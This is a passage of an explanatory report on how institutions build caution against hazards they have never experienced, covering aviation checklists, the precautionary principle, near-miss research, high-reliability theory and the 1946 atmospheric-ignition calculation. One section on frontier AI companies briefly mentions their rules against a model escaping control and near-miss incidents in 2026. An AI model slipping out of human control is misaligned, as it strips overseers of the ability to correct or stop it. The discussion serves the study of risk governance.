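# How institutions build caution against hazards they have never experienced

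## What it means to guard against a hazard no one has met

Most safety rules for dangerous technology date from an accident. Airlines, chemical plants and nuclear operators follow procedures written after people had died. But scientists, governments and companies have sometimes adopted rules before the harm they feared had happened, and they have ignored other early warnings that proved right. Why caution came early in some cases and late in others matters for any new technology whose worst accidents, if they ever come, lie in the future.

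Institutions usually adopt a precaution after an accident, as happened with the pilot's checklist. On 30 October 1935 a prototype Boeing bomber, the Model 299, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed to about 300 feet, stalled, crashed and burned. The pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's own test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. The official findings, preserved in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935), attributed the crash to locked rudder and elevator controls. The investigating board thought a pilot would be unlikely to discover the lock before it was too late. Air Corps staff then wrote checklists for take-off, flight and landing.

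The idea of a checklist already existed. In *The Checklist* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), Walter Boyne cites US Army rules from 1911 for inspecting aircraft before flight, and a British squadron's notes from 1918 that come close to a modern checklist. Pilots still relied on memory, and the written list became standard only after the crash, some two decades later. Aviation has a saying that "checklists are written in blood", which Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) quote in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters.

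Environmental regulation has a similar record. The European Environment Agency published 34 histories of hazards and the official responses to them. In the agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee counts five that describe precautionary action. The agency called the series *Late lessons from early warnings*, so it was presumably looking for cases of delay, and five in 34 is a poor estimate of how often early caution happens.

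### Basic terms

A hazard is a condition or activity that could cause harm, whether or not it ever has. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* uses much the same definition, and extends it to property damage, economic disruption and environmental degradation. Safety engineers distinguish the hazard from the loss that may follow. The Model 299's locked elevator was a hazard while the plane stood on the runway, and the crash was the loss. An unexperienced hazard is one whose feared harm has not yet happened anywhere, or at least not to the institution concerned.

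A near miss is an event that could have caused the feared harm but did not. OSHA, the US workplace regulator, and the National Safety Council also define it as unplanned, and the University of Utah's *A near miss* repeats their definition. Tower said he had tried to release the lock in the air but could not reach it. If he had reached it, the flight might have been a near miss instead of a crash, and the Air Corps might then have had less reason to change anything.

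A precautionary norm is a shared rule or expectation that limits an activity before anyone has observed the harm people fear from it. It can be a law, a condition on a research grant, a company policy, or something that members of a profession expect of each other.

Safety culture means the attitudes and habits with which an organisation's members treat risk in daily work. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its review of the Chernobyl accident, and defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). By that definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and attitudes give nuclear safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". Management contributes policy, money and clear lines of responsibility. Staff contribute by working alertly and asking questions. The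 group thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. It also expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it attached a long list of questions for self-examination.

In a review of research on safety culture, Silbey argues that explaining disasters by culture hides differences of interest and power within an organisation and tends to put the blame on low-level workers. Her objection is strongest where senior managers set the schedule and junior staff are held responsible for the mistakes.

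### Three degrees of inexperience

Institutions can lack experience of a harm in quite different ways.

Sometimes the harm has never occurred anywhere. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they carried lunar microbes, which nobody had detected. An institution in this position has no accident to study, so it needs a substitute for experience to reason from, such as a theory, an analogy with a better-known danger, or a rehearsal.

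In other cases the harm has occurred, but to someone else. Most nuclear operators in 1986 had never had a serious reactor accident. The IAEA's advisers drew their lesson from one Soviet plant, Chernobyl, and addressed it to every organisation whose work affects nuclear safety. Operators elsewhere found it hard to accept that the lesson applied to them, because a manager who would rather not change can usually find some difference in design or training between his own plant and the one that failed.

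Other institutions have had only near misses. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and influenza samples without anyone falling ill. Near misses are harder to dismiss than a theory because they actually happened, but the same event can suggest that the safeguards are failing or that they work.

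A case of one degree may be weak evidence about another. For example, rules adopted after someone else's disaster show little about whether people will act on theory alone. The degree depends on how broadly the harm is described. Laboratory workers have caught infections from their samples many times, but no laboratory is known to have started a pandemic with a virus it had made more dangerous. Much of the disagreement about whether a hazard is "unprecedented" arises because people describe the harm differently.

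### The precautionary principle

The best-known general argument for acting early is the precautionary principle. Its weak form holds that uncertainty does not excuse delay. The standard wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed in 1992. Where "serious or irreversible damage" threatens, governments accepted that incomplete scientific proof does not justify putting off cost-effective steps against environmental degradation.

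The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a reading on which Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only forbids using unsettled science as the sole argument for inaction. On this reading, a government that does nothing because the remedy costs too much has not broken the rule.

The strong form of the precautionary principle requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. It is usually quoted from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists agreed that the proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". In a paper for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Sunstein finds the same idea in the 1982 United Nations World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed while their possible adverse effects are poorly understood. He also notes that the strong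 form covers lesser threats as well as serious or irreversible ones.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. Keeping a new medicine off the market protects people from its side effects but leaves the sick without it, so a rule against unproven risk forbids both selling the medicine and banning it. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the rule is useful in practice because it requires firms to investigate the dangers of their own products. If a product instead counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, a firm can benefit from not investigating.

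Sunstein's objection works best against versions of the precautionary principle that demand proof of perfect safety, which few defenders want. Most ask the proponent to meet a set standard of evidence, which can differ from the standard the regulator must meet. Gee gives the example of Sweden's 1973 chemicals law. A regulator needed only a scientific suspicion of risk (a probability of roughly 10 to 33 per cent, by his estimate) to act against a substance. A manufacturer who wanted to clear a suspect substance had to show its safety beyond reasonable doubt (90 to 99 per cent).

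How much evidence to require before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, while only very strong evidence would justify making people give up cigarettes. When no one has experienced a hazard, often neither side can prove much, so the choice of standard can decide the outcome.

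Philosophers have tried to turn the principle into a formal rule of choice, but their rules differ on which option is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three opinions about what will happen. The example assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to animals.

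| | The additive saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which here means doing nothing. The minimax regret rule measures how far each option falls short of the best choice under each opinion, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, which here is the additive. Neither rule needs probabilities, which makes both appealing when there is no accident record to estimate them from.

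Stephen Gardiner would restrict maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, to cases that meet four conditions: probabilities are unavailable or very unreliable, the decision-makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The last condition is the hardest to establish for a harm that has never happened.

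Precaution also differs from prevention, which means acting against a harm that people already understand. Gee reckons that the dangers of asbestos were known from 1930, so clearing asbestos dust from a workplace after that date was prevention. The European Union's 1999 ban on antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed was precaution, because scientists thought resistance in humans was likely but could not say how likely. Action against the same hazard can change from precaution to prevention over time. Government action against smoking would have been precaution in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 1990s it could only be prevention.

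Gee adds a harder case, in which nobody has yet imagined the specific harm. A regulator can still look at a substance's general properties, such as how long it persists and how far it spreads, and limit substances that would be difficult to recall. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, cites the economists Gollier and Treich for a different distinction between prevention, which manages a risk, and precaution, which manages the wait for better information. The OECD concedes that the boundary is not sharp in practice because science always involves some uncertainty.

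### When a successful precaution looks needless

If an institution takes a precaution and no harm follows, either the precaution worked or the danger was never there. The accident record is the same in both cases, and this ambiguity affects nearly all the evidence about early caution.

The economist Alex Tabarrok describes a dispute over his work on pandemics in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). A critic had said that the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer predicted a disaster that never came. Tabarrok answered that this was partly because governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting the chemicals that destroy ozone. (The treaty was only partly precautionary, because scientists had reported the ozone hole two years earlier.) He argues that the more people believe a warning, the less credit they later give to whoever issued it. He thinks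 this also weakens preparation for the next emergency, because voters reward politicians for handling disasters and seldom for avoiding them. The British inquiry into COVID-19 found that the country's planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease rather than on stopping its spread.

The argument is open to abuse, however, because anyone who raised a false alarm can later claim that the warning prevented a disaster. People still disagree about the year 2000 computer problem for this reason. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers spent years repairing them before 1 January 2000. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, listed failures from the first days of the new year, including a video shop that charged a late fee of $91,250 and a Korean hospital that recorded a newborn's birth date as being in 1900. These failures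 were trivial, which is consistent with either a successful repair or an exaggerated threat. *Averting Disaster*, a post on the blog Quiet Babylon, describes a search for articles that settled the question, which left the impression that few people had tried to do so once the date had passed.

Outside information can sometimes show whether a precaution was necessary. Later research may establish whether the hazard was real, or a comparable institution may have skipped the precaution and shown what happens without it. Without such information, the absence of harm should not count as evidence for or against the precaution. Researchers can still usually establish when a warning appeared, what people knew then and when they adopted a rule. The historical cases are therefore better evidence of how caution arose than of whether it was necessary.

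### Why AI companies raise the question now

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, have written rules against harms that no one has yet experienced, such as losing control of a model. Some incidents in 2026 were closer to near misses. People disagree about whether these companies can learn anything from older industries. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too novel for ordinary safety science, and find familiar weaknesses in the industry: constant rush, bad news that does not reach senior managers, and incentives that favour new functions over safety. But they also object to dwelling on the dangers of hypothetical future systems, including the companies' most extreme fears, because they think this distracts from the systems in use.

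The precautionary principle does not settle how to guard against a hazard no one has experienced. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle helps much as a guide to AI, because experts disagree too deeply about the dangers and precaution could mean giving up very large benefits. Even a clearer principle would not explain what makes an organisation act on it when competitors are pressing ahead.

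This report begins with theory and experiments on learning, which bear on whether people can become careful without an accident. It then covers case histories from physics, space exploration, biology and atmospheric chemistry, followed by cases where warnings led to nothing, because successes alone cannot show why some warnings work and others don't. Studies that compare many warnings at once then give a rough check on the individual stories. After that, the report examines the AI companies' own record, up to December 2026, and compares it with the earlier evidence.

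## Theories and experiments on learning without accidents

An army may go decades without a battle, and an airline without a fatal crash, but each has to be ready for one. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn from events this rare. A sample of fewer than one is an event that never took place, such as an accident that nearly happened or was only imagined.

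### Getting more from few events

March and colleagues describe two strategies. An organisation can study its few events more closely, or it can simulate the experience it lacks.

Closer study works because an accident involves a long series of decisions, instrument readings and conversations, and investigators can learn from each of them, including those that made no difference to the outcome. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) recommends this approach to commercial aviation, where accidents are becoming rare. The foundation warns that people who learn only from rare events will have few chances to learn. It wants airlines to look at how work is done as well as how it turns out, so that they also learn from uneventful flights.

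*Experiencing the Improbable*, a paper on organisational learning, distinguishes two views of rare events. In the first, a rare event is a probability, which people usually calculate from how often the event has happened. In the second, it is a unique event that people try to make sense of. An insurer setting a premium needs the frequency, while an engineer who finds a cracked part can often act on that single case. An institution has no frequency to calculate for a hazard it has never experienced, so its people have to reason more like the engineer.

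Simulation can break the hard question of how likely a disaster is into several easier ones. Suppose a disaster at a chemical plant requires three safeguards to fail during the same operation, and they fail independently, in one of every 10, 20 and 50 operations respectively. The disaster should then happen once in 10,000 operations (10 × 20 × 50). Over 1,000 operations the plant will probably have no disaster, but it will have about 100 failures of the first safeguard, 50 of the second and 20 of the third. Managers can use those counts to estimate the risk of a disaster they have never seen.

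The method's weak point is that it assumes the safeguards fail independently. If a power cut disables all three at once, the real risk could be many times higher than estimated, and the separate counts might not reveal this. The method also works only for routes to disaster that somebody has already thought of.

People can read the same near miss as a warning or as a reassurance, so agreeing on what near misses mean is harder than counting them. March and colleagues distinguish an organisation's need for its members to agree on an interpretation from its need for the interpretation to be right. These needs can conflict, because a group may agree on a comfortable but wrong story. March and colleagues do not promise that their methods produce agreement, valid knowledge or even the organisation's survival.

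### Trial and error or foresight

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more sceptical of imagined dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular harms, with resilience, the ability to cope with harms once they appear and learn from them. He thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation, because people foresee few of the dangers that eventually matter and so waste much of what they spend on prevention. But he argued that small trials reveal mistakes while they are still easy to correct.

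Wildavsky called the opposite policy "trial without error". He argued that people can do nothing at all if they must first know how each action will turn out. New technology also removes old dangers, so a society that blocks it keeps those dangers. This resembles Sunstein's complaint that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, but Wildavsky also argued that fewer trials mean fewer discovered mistakes, so a society that avoids trials may become less safe over time as well as poorer.

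Trial and error works only if people notice an error soon, trace it to its cause, and can still do better afterwards. Some hazards do not meet these conditions. The cancers that asbestos causes usually appear decades after exposure, and by then employers had exposed millions of workers. A catastrophe that nobody can recover from leaves no chance to do better. If each use of a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 100 uses without one is about 37 per cent (0.99^100), and the safe uses may look no different from the one that causes it.

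Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people could predict well and knew how to prevent. A hazard that an institution has never experienced seldom meets that standard, and trial and error is also a poor way to learn about it if the harm would be irreversible. One alternative is to start an activity on a small scale and expand it in stages. This helps when a small version would cause a small version of the harm, but much less when the harm appears only above some threshold.

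Wildavsky's argument is strongest against restrictions that also prevent people from finding out whether the danger is real, such as a ban on all research into a suspected hazard. A rule that allows the research inside strong containment prevents much less learning.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies cause accidents that no organisation can prevent, even if it foresees the danger. He was writing after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted. According to his theory, if a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster that operators do not understand while it is happening. Complex interactions mean that parts affect each other in ways that designers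 did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow called such accidents normal because, however rare they are, they result from how the system is built.

More safeguards may not help, since each one is another part that can fail or mislead. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) gives the example of two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings added to the confusion. Reorganising the staff also has limits. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises on the spot, but a tightly coupled system also needs them to act together under central direction, and Perrow thought an organisation could not fully have both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

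Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied organisations that seemed to run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electrical grid operators. These are called high-reliability organisations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) explains the five attributes that came out of this research.

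| Attribute | What people in the organisation do |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | They assume that there are kinds of failure they have not yet seen, study near misses, and take a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough |
| Reluctance to simplify interpretations | They bring in colleagues with varied training, who challenge each other's explanations of an event |
| Sensitivity to operations | A small group constantly checks whether the system's behaviour follows from its known inputs |
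| Commitment to resilience | Teams practise improvising, and practise forming new teams at short notice |
| Under-specification of structures | Anyone can raise an alarm and halt work, and news of an anomaly spreads widely instead of going up a fixed chain |

Preoccupation with failure matters most for hazards an institution has never experienced, because it leads people to treat a lack of accidents as a reason to keep looking. It is also hard to sustain, because a manager who treats good results as a warning has to justify the cost of that caution every year to people who see only the good results.

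The evidence for the high-reliability school has two weaknesses. The researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their studies cannot show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. These organisations also had plenty of experience. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes every day at sea, and many of its rules date from fatal accidents. Dietterich cites Paul Scharre's account of how the US Navy brought high-reliability practices to its Aegis cruisers, which carry an automated air-defence system. The Navy did this after one of the cruisers, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing everyone on board.

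Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories by considering time. Perrow may be right that a disaster is eventually inevitable, but this matters little in practice if the wait is much longer than the system's working life. For example, a reactor that would average one disaster in 10,000 years has a risk of about 0.4 per cent over 40 years of operation, which its owner might reasonably accept. But 400 such reactors would average 1.6 disasters between them in the same 40 years, which can matter a great deal to everyone else.

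Shrivastava and colleagues also allow for change within an organisation. A good safety record encourages complacency, and staff find quicker ways of working that depart from the written procedure. This resembles the normalization of deviance that sociologists later identified in NASA's conduct before the *Challenger* accident. The shortcuts do no harm in ordinary conditions, but in an emergency people suddenly have to work together using the written procedure, and they are out of practice. On this account, high-reliability theory explains how an organisation resists the decline, and normal accident theory explains what happens once the decline has gone too far.

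Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, proposes a practical link between the theories. Incidents are bound to occur in a complex system, so an organisation should encourage people to report as many as possible and use the reports to make later ones less severe. This works only if the hazard produces small incidents before large ones. It also means a rise in reported incidents may be a sign of better safety work, which can be hard to explain to a regulator or a newspaper.

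### Plans that mainly reassure

Organisations that cannot learn from incidents can still write plans, but the sociologist Lee Clarke doubted that this always helps. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he examined plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. He called many of them "fantasy documents". The planners had little relevant experience, and the plans served mainly to persuade other people that the organisation had the danger under control.

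In Clarke's explanation, planners who know nothing about an event compare it with one they do know. They may treat a huge oil spill as a larger version of a small one, or a flight from radiation as similar to an ordinary evacuation. The comparison lets them fill the plan with definite numbers, such as how many boats, buses and hours are needed, which makes an uncertain situation look like a manageable risk. Clarke thought the planners were usually not lying and that many believed their own plans.

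When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, the oil industry already had an approved plan for a very large spill in those waters. But the response barge was not loaded and ready, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. On Long Island, Suffolk County officials objected to a plan before any accident happened. They decided in 1983 that the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant could not be evacuated safely. They refused to take part in the owner's plan, and the plant never entered commercial service.

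A plan for an unprecedented event can be more than a fantasy. Writing it can expose missing equipment, and rehearsing it can show which of its numbers are wrong. Clarke's work suggests asking whether anyone has tested the plan, whether the equipment exists, and whether the people it depends on have agreed to their roles. Critics could have asked all three questions about Alaska's oil spill plans before the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989.

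### Reading about a risk and sampling it

These theories make assumptions about how people react to dangers they have only heard about. Psychologists have tested such reactions with small gambles. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave such gambles to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option. Each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option, and the students could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

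Each student worked on three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. The "better option" is the one with the higher average payoff, and an option pays 0 when its listed outcome does not happen.

| Better option | Other option | Chose the better option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
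| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in every problem the difference was in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted. Students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted, while students who read the odds chose as if they mattered more. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the one with a 20 per cent chance of winning 4.

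The third row of the table resembles a decision about a precaution. Students could either lose 3 for certain or take a 10 per cent risk of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Most of those who had read the odds chose the certain loss, while most of those who had sampled outcomes took the gamble. Those who gambled after sampling included all twelve who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied, and six of the other thirteen.

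Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each option. If an option has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a person who draws from it seven times has about a 93 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 7) of never seeing the disaster. With 15 draws, the chance is still about 86 per cent. A person would need 69 draws for an even chance of seeing the disaster at least once, and 299 for a 95 per cent chance.

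Larger samples reduce the error, but people are still more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10 per cent event. On average the event turns up twice, and 285 people see exactly that. Another 323 see it more often, while 392 see it once or never and will probably think it rarer than it is. Recent draws also counted for more than early ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among them. The average payoff in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of final choices, against 59 per cent for the first half.

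Other researchers asked whether the students had misjudged anything. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap came from sampling error, according to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). On this view, people judged sensibly from unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino think people give rare events too little weight even beyond what sampling error explains. A later analysis by Wulff and colleagues (2018) of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people partly supports both sides. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when there was almost no sampling error.

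The dispute affects which remedy would work. Organisations could solve the problem by pooling their accident records if small samples were its only cause, but better records will not be enough if people also neglect rare events that they have counted correctly.

A clear warning can also lose its effect. In later experiments, people who knew the odds chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. At first they tended to prefer the certain loss, but after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds they favoured the gamble. An organisation made cautious by a warning might similarly relax as months pass without an accident.

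A written description of a hazard does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Hertwig and colleagues open with the example of parents who read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever after a common combined vaccine, and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated many children has seldom seen either. Because of that experience, the doctor gives the side effects too little weight, but may still make the wiser choice about vaccination. People who react strongly to a described danger will sometimes raise a false alarm.

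The experiments only loosely resemble institutional decisions. The largest possible loss was 64 US cents, the rarest event had a probability of 2.5 per cent, and each student decided alone. Companies and governments have specialists, written rules and budgets, which could correct an individual's error, or entrench it if the specialists have all seen the same accident-free record.

### How people judge a near miss

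A near miss is more vivid than a stated probability, but people may draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about equally after a success and after a near miss, even though chance had helped to prevent failure in the near miss. Their ratings after a failure differed from both.

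In further experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than participants who did not. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the probability they would calculate. Near misses lowered the feeling of risk without necessarily lowering the estimate of how likely a failure was. If the same thing happens in an organisation, its managers could become bolder even though its official risk assessment has not changed.

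Some relaxation after a safe outcome is reasonable, and Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation too. An engineer might think a part's failure rate is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent per mission, which makes the average risk 5.5 per cent. After three missions without a failure, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, lowers that figure to about 4.9 per cent. This justifies slightly less worry but not dropping the precaution, and if the part came close to breaking on one of the missions, the engineer may have reason to worry more.

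How people describe a near miss affects how cautious they are afterwards. In later experiments on hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, participants took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more willing to take precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Messages from an organisation can also help. In three studies, short prompts about accountability, the importance of the project and aversion to risk led business students and NASA managers to examine near misses more critically.

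Research on pilots complicates the advice about accountability. Pilots learned from a close call when they imagined how they could have reduced the danger. Having to answer to superiors made them less likely to think this way. The two findings are compatible if people look harder for mistakes when they feel responsible for the result, but less hard when their boss might discover a mistake of their own.

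### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than organisations with none on record. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 79 and 12 per cent would remain after two years.

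The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) is, taken at face value, discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn without accidents. It includes Desai's comparison of two space shuttle flights. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of *Atlantis* and damaged a booster rocket, but NASA went ahead with the mission and did little to follow up. In 2003 foam struck *Columbia*, and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven crew. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes. Desai advises organisations to analyse near misses and small failures, which they tend to neglect, instead of waiting for a large one.

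The statistics behind such findings have a serious problem, however. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested a common method in this field, which predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so there was no learning to detect. In one such set of data, each past failure still appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant. When they repeated the exercise 1,000 times, the method correctly found no effect less than 1 per cent of the time.

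Part of the error comes from how successes and failures are counted. Attempts that share the same number of earlier failures, say two, must form a run of successes followed by one failure, because that failure raises the count to three and starts a new group. Within every group, failure therefore comes after the largest number of successes. A calculation that holds the number of failures constant will make success appear to cause failure, and will then make past failures appear to improve performance. Running totals also break an assumption behind the usual significance tests, so chance patterns appear significant too often.

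Bennett and Snyder then studied 111,719 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. When they applied the standard method to centres that had opened during that period, they found apparent learning from failure, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. When they used a method that avoids the trap, they found no direct evidence of learning. A patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher if the centre's previous patient had died that quickly, against a usual risk of about 1 per cent. Failure may not have made surgeons worse, since a temporary problem with staff or equipment could affect two patients in a row. The records identify the transplant centre but not the surgeon, so learning by individual surgeons might not show up in them.

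Bennett and Snyder name the launch study among those that use the standard approach, but add that their results do not necessarily refute it, because the studies differ in their details, some of which may reduce the problem. The launch figures are therefore suggestive at best. Fieldwork gives a reason to expect less learning than the statistics imply, because staff who expect blame have a good reason to keep a failure to themselves. Bennett and Snyder quote the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually answered 2 to 5 per cent. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they answered 70 to 90 per cent.

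An organisation without accidents of its own can also study those of other organisations. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) analysed the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways whose accident rates were far from their targets benefited less from their own experience and more from that of other railways. A company performing about as well as it expects may see little reason to learn from others. Bennett and Snyder list this study too among those with a vulnerable method, so it supports this plausible idea only weakly.

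Organisations can fail to pass on a safety lesson even when they use the same equipment. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. The deflector was not the main cause of the crash, which the official account says began when a tyre ran over a strip of metal. But only two airlines flew Concorde, and after five years they still had not agreed on a modification.

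### Hazards with no record at all

Every industry study of this kind needs failures to count. A hazard that has never been experienced provides none, so statistics can at most set an upper limit on the risk. If an activity has gone well n times, and each occasion was an independent trial with the same risk, then a risk above roughly 3/n would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of causing a failure. So 300 safe uses make a risk above 1 per cent per use unlikely, but they cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from zero. The limit also stops applying when the activity changes, and a new technology may change with every version.

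The experiments also show how people treat a danger they have never experienced, which they can know only through description. The students who read the odds gave rare events a great deal of weight, which suggests that a warning could lead to precautions without any accident. But these students had exact, undisputed odds from someone they had no reason to distrust, which people who receive real warnings usually lack. A scientist who warns of a harm that has never occurred has to estimate the odds, often from theory alone, and then convince colleagues who may have careers or money at stake.

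## Physicists' calculations before the first bomb test and new colliders

Physicists have several times asked whether an experiment might destroy the world. They relied on calculation rather than a trial run because nobody would survive a bad result. The two best-documented cases are the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, and a particle collider that began running in 2000. Physicists understood the forces involved well enough to attempt an answer, whereas AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

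### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met in secret with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb. In Compton's account, which Nautilus retells, Oppenheimer explained that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make light atoms fuse and release more energy. If fusion in the air or the sea heated nearby atoms enough to fuse as well, the reaction might spread across the planet.

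The best-known calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, Trinity, so the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail. The report compares how fast heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, because a fusion reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more than it loses.

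Nitrogen was the most dangerous potential source of energy, because the other common nuclei in air are more stable and yield less. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so Konopinski and his colleagues made the most pessimistic assumptions they could: that nuclei reacted whenever they collided, that each collision released as much energy as any likely reaction could, and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced.

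Most of the energy loss came through electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which radiate it away, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything. The three physicists found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was thin near 100 billion degrees, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. A bomb that could would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, radiation escaping through so much hot air would collide with electrons and take further energy from them, which would stop the reaction.

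Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They gave no probability, but wrote that some more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility. They considered further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The only known limit on the risk comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published it in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Multiplying three in a million by the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 gives about 7,000 expected deaths.

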